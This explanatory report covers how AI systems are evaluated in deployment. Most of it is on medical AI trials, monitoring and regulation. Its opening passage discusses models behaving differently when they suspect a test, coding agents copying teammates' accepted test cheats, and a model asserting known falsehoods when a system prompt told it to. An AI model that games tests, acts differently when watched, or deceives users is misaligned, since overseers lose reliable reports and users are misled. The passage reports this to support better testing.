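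Evaluators could run the same scenario with and without details that reveal it is a test, such as invented company names, and measure the change in behavior. This would be better than comparing cases in which the model suspected a test with cases in which it did not. Extreme scenarios probably arouse more suspicion and also offer more temptation, so the two groups would differ in more than suspicion.

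### What model tests can still show

Some behavior carries over from one setting to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Its developer could have learned something useful about its behavior in teams by testing it alone.

With no cheats in 84 attempts, the true cheating rate in that setting could still be almost 4%. A problem that no correct program can solve may also look like a test of honesty. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Evaluators therefore should not assume that the same company's models will always behave best.

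Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Model tests are better at finding the pervasive kind, since it should appear in many of the settings an evaluator might try. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Model tests can also protect every later customer, because a developer that finds a dangerous tendency before release can retrain the model or withhold it. Testing every deployment would be impractical. Five scaffolds, four sets of permissions, three groups of users and three review arrangements make 180 combinations, and running 300 cases of each would take 54,000 runs for every new model.

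Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model tests are useful and often necessary. They propose testing models with a few fixed scaffolds. Hazard analysis could help choose additional settings. For an agent that writes code, Vaid's results are a good reason to include a setting where the agent can see a cheat that has been accepted.

### Dividing responsibility

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety is mostly not a property of the model. If it were, liability would be simple, because the developer would answer for any failure of the model's safeguards. They suggest instead assigning responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

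When a company's coding agents share a file like the one in Vaid's experiments, the developer can train the model to report faulty tests, which Claude Opus 5.5 shows is feasible. It can also test the model in a team and publish the result. But only the company can decide when its software labels code as accepted. Vaid recommends applying that label only after the code passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings from honest agents arrive first. A company that skips these steps bears much of the responsibility if cheating spreads. The developer bears more if it advertised the model as reliable in teams after testing it only on its own.

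The deployer also controls the system prompt, which can directly affect the model's honesty. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts instructing it to assert low-harm claims it knew to be false. A company that writes such a prompt has decided to mislead its users, but the developer can still train the model to refuse.

For this division to work, deployers have to know what the developer tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-part statement:

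1. The level of the claim, such as the model's answers or a complete deployment.
2. The evidence about the model alone.
3. The evidence about its interaction with users.
4. The scaffold, and whether the evaluator varied it.
5. The users, tasks and oversight.
6. The combinations of model, scaffold and context that the evidence supports.

A developer could complete the statement for the settings it tested and enter "not measured" for the others. A deployer could then test whatever its own system adds, such as permission to make payments.

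A small clinic or company may lack the staff to test its own setup. A developer that sells to thousands of them could test the most common setup at a much lower cost per customer. Customers would still have to report failures, because the developer may not see them otherwise. Each side would also need to tell the other about changes, such as a new model version or a new permission that takes the system outside the settings the developer tested.

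## Study designs, from silent trials to randomized trials

A clinic or company can test a system in its own setting in stages, usually starting with a test on past records, followed by a silent trial, a small live study, a randomized trial, and then monitoring for as long as the system is in use. The first two stages don't affect anyone's care, so they are the best time to reject or repair a weak system. Evaluators should write down beforehand what result would stop them at each stage, because a team that has spent a year on a system can otherwise find a reason to carry on after almost any result.

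### Tests on past records

A retrospective test runs a model on cases whose outcomes are already known. It can detect poor accuracy, poor calibration and groups of patients for whom the model works badly. It can also show that a model predicts the wrong outcome, if the records contain another outcome to compare. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as need, so the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. Correcting the prediction target would have raised the percentage of flagged patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

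Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, used this stage to narrow the use of their model, EAGLE. It analyzes a microscope image of a lung tumor and estimates the probability of a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. They tested it on 1,742 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which had also supplied the training slides. The AUC was 0.90 for samples from the original tumor but only 0.75 for samples from places where the cancer had spread, so they used only samples from original tumors in the next stage.

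A retrospective test can't show whether live data will arrive complete and on time, or what people will do with the output. The process should stop at this stage if the test shows that the model would make current practice worse, or that it fails for patients whom the hospital has no other way to assess.

### EAGLE's silent trial

At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a lung cancer sample normally goes through a rapid EGFR test, which takes about two days, and full genetic sequencing, which takes about 18. The rapid test consumes tissue from a tiny biopsy, and up to a quarter of cases are then unsuitable for sequencing. EAGLE needs only the image. Campanella and colleagues proposed skipping the rapid test when EAGLE's score was very low, suggesting no mutation, or very high, suggesting a mutation. Samples with scores in between would have the rapid test as usual, and sequencing would still confirm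 positive results.

The researchers chose three pairs of cutoffs using 374 earlier samples and fixed them before the trial. Choosing them on the trial's own samples would have inflated the results. From May to August 2024, software checked every hour for new slides from suitable patients, ran EAGLE on them and stored the scores. The scores did not affect care and were later checked against sequencing results. The AUC on 197 samples was 0.890, almost the same as on the earlier samples (0.896).

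In the table, negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right when EAGLE and the rapid test work together.

| Cutoffs | Rapid tests avoided: earlier samples | Rapid tests avoided: silent trial | Negative predictive value: earlier samples | Negative predictive value: silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 25% | 18% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Middle | 39% | 37% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
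| Loosest | 43% | 43% | 95.2% | 96.3% |

The rapid test alone had a negative predictive value of 95.4% in 1,685 earlier patients. If the combined procedure's value had been clearly lower, the process should have stopped, because a patient with a missed mutation may get the wrong first treatment. The combined procedure did slightly better at all three settings, but the trial had only 197 samples. With the strictest cutoffs, the confidence interval ran from 94.1% to 99.3%, so the procedure could still be slightly worse than the rapid test. Campanella and colleagues conclude that it is no worse, which is likely but not certain.

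The trial also tested the connections between the scanner, the laboratory's software and the model. EAGLE's result was ready a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the sample for molecular testing.

However, nobody skipped a rapid test during the trial. The cutoffs would have made 43% of the tests unnecessary, but pathologists who saw the scores might have ordered some of them anyway. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly points out that a silent trial can't show a reduction in workload. The trial also couldn't show whether skipping tests would have left enough tissue to sequence more samples. Patients whose samples run out before sequencing have the most to gain, but they have no sequencing result to compare with EAGLE's prediction. EAGLE also tended to do worse on small samples.

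Many silent trials test less than this one did. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found on site. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap. Their group is writing guidance, and McCradden told the trade publication mivision that silent trials should eventually become mandatory.

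The guidance will have to cover how to check the reference answers. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI and human staff each extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error caused nearly half of the disagreements. In a silent trial that used the staff's answers as the reference, all of the disagreements would have counted as AI errors.

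Silent trials also have an ethical problem, which *Transforming sepsis management* raises. The software may produce a useful warning about a patient, and nobody will see it. With EAGLE this did patients little harm, because they all had the usual tests. Withholding warnings is harder to defend for a sepsis model, although nobody knows before a trial whether its warnings help. An independent clinician could review only the most extreme warnings, but the trial would then no longer be completely silent.

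### Small live studies

In a small live study, a few operators use the output with real patients. Researchers can see whether the output arrives in time and whether the operators understand it and act on it. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this stage. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it was developed with 151 experts and covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces part of the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI. Among other things, researchers must describe the intended users, current practice and how the system will fit into care.

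A small study can't reliably detect rare harms. If none of 50 patients comes to harm, the true rate could still be about 6%. A small study can also miss faults that depend on scale, such as AI Consult's slow responses after launch, and its volunteers may be keener on the system than their colleagues are.

The study should stop if the system plausibly causes serious harm. It should also stop if operators ignore most of the correct warnings, because a large trial would mainly measure how often people ignore warnings. The team would do better to fix the workflow and repeat the small study first.

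### What to randomize

A randomized trial comparing the new workflow with usual care is the most reliable way to find out whether the workflow changes outcomes. The simplest design assigns each patient at random to one or the other. But a clinician who has seen ten warnings from the AI tool about a drug's dose may start prescribing the drug correctly for everyone, including patients in the comparison group. This effect, called contamination, makes the tool look less effective than it is.

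Suppose a tool cuts the error rate from 50% to 40%, but the comparison group picks up 3 points of the benefit. The trial will measure a difference of 7 points instead of 10. The number of patients needed rises roughly as follows, where c is the share of the benefit that leaks:

Increase in sample size = 1 ÷ (1 − c)²

With 30% leakage, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

Assigning clinicians instead of patients, as the Kenyan trial did, avoids much of this contamination, but colleagues at the same clinic can still learn from one another. Assigning whole clinics prevents most of it but leaves few units to compare.

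In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the new workflow on a randomly chosen date. Researchers compare each clinic with its own past and with clinics that have not yet switched, which helps them separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. The design suits organizations that intend to give every site the tool. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Manz and colleagues that used this design in cancer care. Predicting which patients were likely to die and prompting clinicians led to more conversations about patients' goals for their care.

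### How many patients a trial needs

In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed in about 2% of patients. Suppose a new trial aims to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. For two equal groups of patients, the usual formula is:

Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The trial needs about 10,800 patients per group.

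This assumes that patients are independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation measures that similarity, and researchers multiply the sample by:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intracluster correlation

With 90 patients per clinician and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89. The trial then needs about 20,400 patients and 227 clinicians in each group, whereas the Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians in total.

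Adding more patients from the same clinicians would not solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provides no more information than 100 independent patients, so the trial would need at least 108 clinicians per group however long it ran. Assigning whole clinics would be harder still, requiring about 75,000 patients per group with 600 patients per clinic and the same correlation.

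Randomizing individual patients avoids the design effect but allows more contamination. In this example, individual and cluster randomization need the same number of patients if about 27% of the benefit reaches the control group. If less does, individual randomization needs fewer patients, although the trial will still underestimate the benefit.

Detecting small effects requires large trials. To detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.75%, a trial would need about 46,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. By contrast, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 completed trials with a median of 335 participants. A trial of that size could detect a fall in documentation errors from 50% to 35%, but at a 2% failure rate, each group would be expected to have only about three treatment failures.

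Before a trial starts, researchers should set the smallest benefit worth having and the largest harm they would accept. If the confidence interval excludes a worthwhile benefit, the organization should drop or redesign the workflow, even if the model is accurate. If the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and an unacceptable harm, as in PROTEUS, the trial is inconclusive. An independent committee can check the results partway through and stop the trial if it finds harm.

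Two reporting guidelines cover this stage. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial's plan, which should describe the system, the workflow and how inputs and outputs are handled. CONSORT-AI applies to the final report, which should cover how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what errors occurred. Following these guidelines doesn't improve a weak trial, though it helps readers recognize one.

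### Separating the model from the interface

The trial by Manz and colleagues tested predictions and prompts as a package, so it can't show how much the model contributed. The prompts might have worked almost as well with a simpler way of choosing patients. A factorial trial can separate such effects by varying two things independently. For a tool like AI Consult, the trial could vary the content of the alert and the way it appears. The table shows invented rates of treatment error.

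| | Bell that clinicians can ignore | Pop-up that they must acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder to check the plan | 50% | 46% |
| The model's advice | 48% | 38% |

The model's advice reduces errors by 2 points with the bell and by 8 points with the pop-up. Researchers who compared only the bell without advice and the pop-up with advice would find a 12-point improvement and might credit all of it to the model. But 4 of those points come from the pop-up alone, 2 come from the advice alone, and the other 6 appear only when the two are combined.

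A factorial trial can estimate the average effects of the model and the display from the same patients. Detecting a 6-point interaction between the two takes about four times as many patients as detecting a 6-point average effect. A practical compromise would be to run the factorial trial on a common outcome, such as prescribing errors, and then test the best combination against usual care on patients' health.

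### When success looks like failure

Monitoring after launch can detect broken data feeds, rising alert volumes and loss of calibration. It is much less useful for finding their causes, partly because a successful system changes the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. In a silent trial, where staff don't see the flags, the model's positive predictive value is 40%. Once staff see the flags, they treat these patients early and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The measured predictive value falls to 20%, although the model is just as good at finding patients in danger. If 10 unflagged patients also deteriorate in both cases, measured sensitivity falls too, from 80% (40 of 50) to 67% (20 of 30).

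An engineer who mistakes this for drift might recalibrate the model so that it gives similar patients a 20% risk. If that puts these patients below the alert threshold, staff will stop treating them early, and the number who deteriorate will return to 40. Fosset and colleagues describe the same danger in retraining a model on data collected after its launch.

A model can underestimate patients' risk because treatment improved their outcomes, even when its training data comes from before the model was in use. Rudzicz recalls a model that appeared to find that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had been treating patients with both conditions more aggressively, often in intensive care, so more of them survived. Sending such patients home because of their low predicted risk could have killed some of them.

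The hospital could find out what has happened by randomly hiding some of the flags. If the model still works, about 40% of the patients with hidden flags will deteriorate, compared with 20% of those whose flags are shown. About 80 patients in each group would be enough to detect that difference reliably. But once a hospital has good evidence that the flags save people, hiding them is hard to justify.

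Poursoltan and colleagues suggest several alternatives when randomization isn't possible. One is regression discontinuity, which compares patients on either side of the alert threshold. If staff act on scores of 60 or more, patients who score 59 and 60 should be similar, except that only those who score 60 trigger an alert. A sudden drop in deterioration at 60 would suggest that the alerts help. The method gives little information about patients far from the threshold, and it fails if staff also act on scores just below 60.

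Monitoring needs stopping rules too. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model loses calibration in patients aged 70 or over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group and finds that a change in workflow has altered when the inputs arrive. Engineers recalibrate the model, test it silently for seven days and switch the alerts back on. A week is long enough to find broken software, but it may include too few cases of sepsis to confirm the calibration, and it is too short to test a model that predicts death within 30 days.

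Fosset and colleagues would run another trial if worsening performance might be affecting patients. For example, they would introduce the corrected model at different clinics on random dates. After a major failure or a change in how doctors define the disease, they would withdraw the system until a full trial showed that it worked.

### Are trials too slow?

Few AI systems reach a randomized trial. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomized trials. The counts may contain some errors because a language model helped sort the studies. They also leave out trials published after September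 2025, including the one in Kenya.

In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 trials of clinical AI of all kinds, 70 of which reported a positive main result. These results may be too encouraging. Rudzicz points out that most of the trials took place at a single center and that researchers may have left disappointing trials unpublished.

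*Position* calls for policies that reward prospective studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, want preregistered, multicenter trials in real workflows. The case for trials rests largely on results like those from Kenya and Nigeria, where better notes or favorable opinions did not show that patients were better off.

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials are poorly suited to AI. A trial usually takes at least a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Medical practice can also change. In 2016, for example, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, and models built on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Results from one hospital also may not hold at another.

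The change of definition is a weaker objection to a randomized trial than it seems, because it would affect both groups at the same time and the comparison between them would remain fair. It would be a much more serious problem for a before-and-after study. Differences between hospitals are a problem for every kind of study, but a trial at many sites can at least measure them.

The more serious objection is that the model may be replaced. One response is to test the workflow rather than a single version of the model. The trial's plan would specify which changes the developer may make and which checks a new version must pass. Researchers would compare patients with and without the tool during the same months, whichever version was running. The result would describe the workflow as the organization maintains it. The result could still hide a bad version, because the effects of a helpful model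 in the first half of the trial and a harmful one in the second might cancel out.

Fosset and colleagues propose a platform trial, which can add a new version of the model as another group and drop an old version under rules set in advance. This gives a separate result for each version but needs more patients. Researchers also have to compare each version with control patients from the same period, since earlier patients may have differed.

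Trials can be faster than critics suggest. Penda's clinics recorded almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. If about 100 clinicians handled them, each would have seen 90 patients in roughly a month. A network with 450 such clinicians could enroll enough patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% quite quickly, although ethics approval, training and follow-up calls would add time. Faster enrollment does not shorten the wait for outcomes that take longer to appear. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, had to wait up to two years for interval cancers.

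Rudzicz argues that staged testing is faster in the long run, because a failed launch causes a backlash and forces everyone to start again. That is plausible, but he gives no figures for how often failed launches have this effect.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Fosset and colleagues still want trials before new or high-risk systems launch, and would skip them only for low-risk models that have already done well elsewhere. A reasonable policy would be to run a randomized trial when a workflow is new and its errors could seriously harm someone. When the model is later changed within the same workflow, a silent trial and close monitoring may be enough, unless the new version gives noticeably different advice.

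### BenchmarkCards and FRAME

Two proposals aim to provide better evidence before an organization commits to a trial. Raman and colleagues combine their BenchmarkCards with a procedure called staged evaluation:

1. Compare the benchmark's card with the planned use and list the differences.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of messages from real users.
3. Measure how much performance drops under those conditions, and improve the model if the drop is large.
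4. Rank the outcome assumptions, such as whether users follow the advice, by importance and by how much is already known.
5. Test the most important ones in behavioral studies or randomized trials.

This order makes sense because the cheap tests come first and help determine what the expensive ones should measure. Raman and colleagues also propose a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that a hospital doesn't have to repeat work others have done. They answer the objection about cost by saying that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples.

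Raman and colleagues propose testing whether benchmark conversations and real ones come from the same distribution, but with 20 conversations, such a test will often fail to detect even a large difference. Evaluators would do better to decide how large a drop they can tolerate and collect enough data to rule out anything bigger.

The last stage of the procedure also needs a comparison with usual practice. Raman and colleagues consider a system safe to deploy once its performance in use is close to its benchmark performance, but a system can meet that standard without improving on usual practice.

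FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, would study large numbers of users outside their workplaces. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of paid or volunteer panelists would work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The software would record how many steps they took, whether they overrode the AI and whether they gave up on it. Panelists would also describe what happened in their own words. Automated chatbot sessions would run the same tasks for comparison, and a "metrics hub" would turn the results into measures such as rework, over-reliance and extra effort for particular groups.

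This could reveal problems with users' wording and understanding much more cheaply than a separate study at every company. It would fit best between a silent trial and a small live study. But the panelists would work on stand-in tasks, without the deadlines, colleagues and consequences of a real job. The Oxford role-play had the same weakness. Panelists' own reports can also be wrong, as the developers' estimates were in METR's experiment. Comparing panelists' sessions with automated ones shows what people add or lose, but measuring the AI's benefit would also require panelists who did the tasks without it.

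### What regulators ask for

According to Fosset and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now oversees medical AI throughout its life and expects local monitoring to continue after release. It also accepts a Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance how it intends to update a device. In the sepsis example, the plan would cover a minor recalibration but not a new model architecture. Fosset and colleagues say the EU AI Act similarly emphasizes documented changes and continuing oversight for high-risk health AI. Such plans make it easier to run a trial across several versions of a device because the researchers know beforehand which changes to expect.

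A hospital can't take FDA authorization as evidence that an AI device improves care. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. The researchers linked only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials and found that just three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. They searched trial registries and publications, so they would have missed unpublished studies.

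Silent trials can fall under regulation too. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the US they usually qualify for a faster ethics review. The review board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device, which would bring further requirements. It also requires checks for bias between groups of patients. Before the system can affect care, researchers must document how it handles difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.
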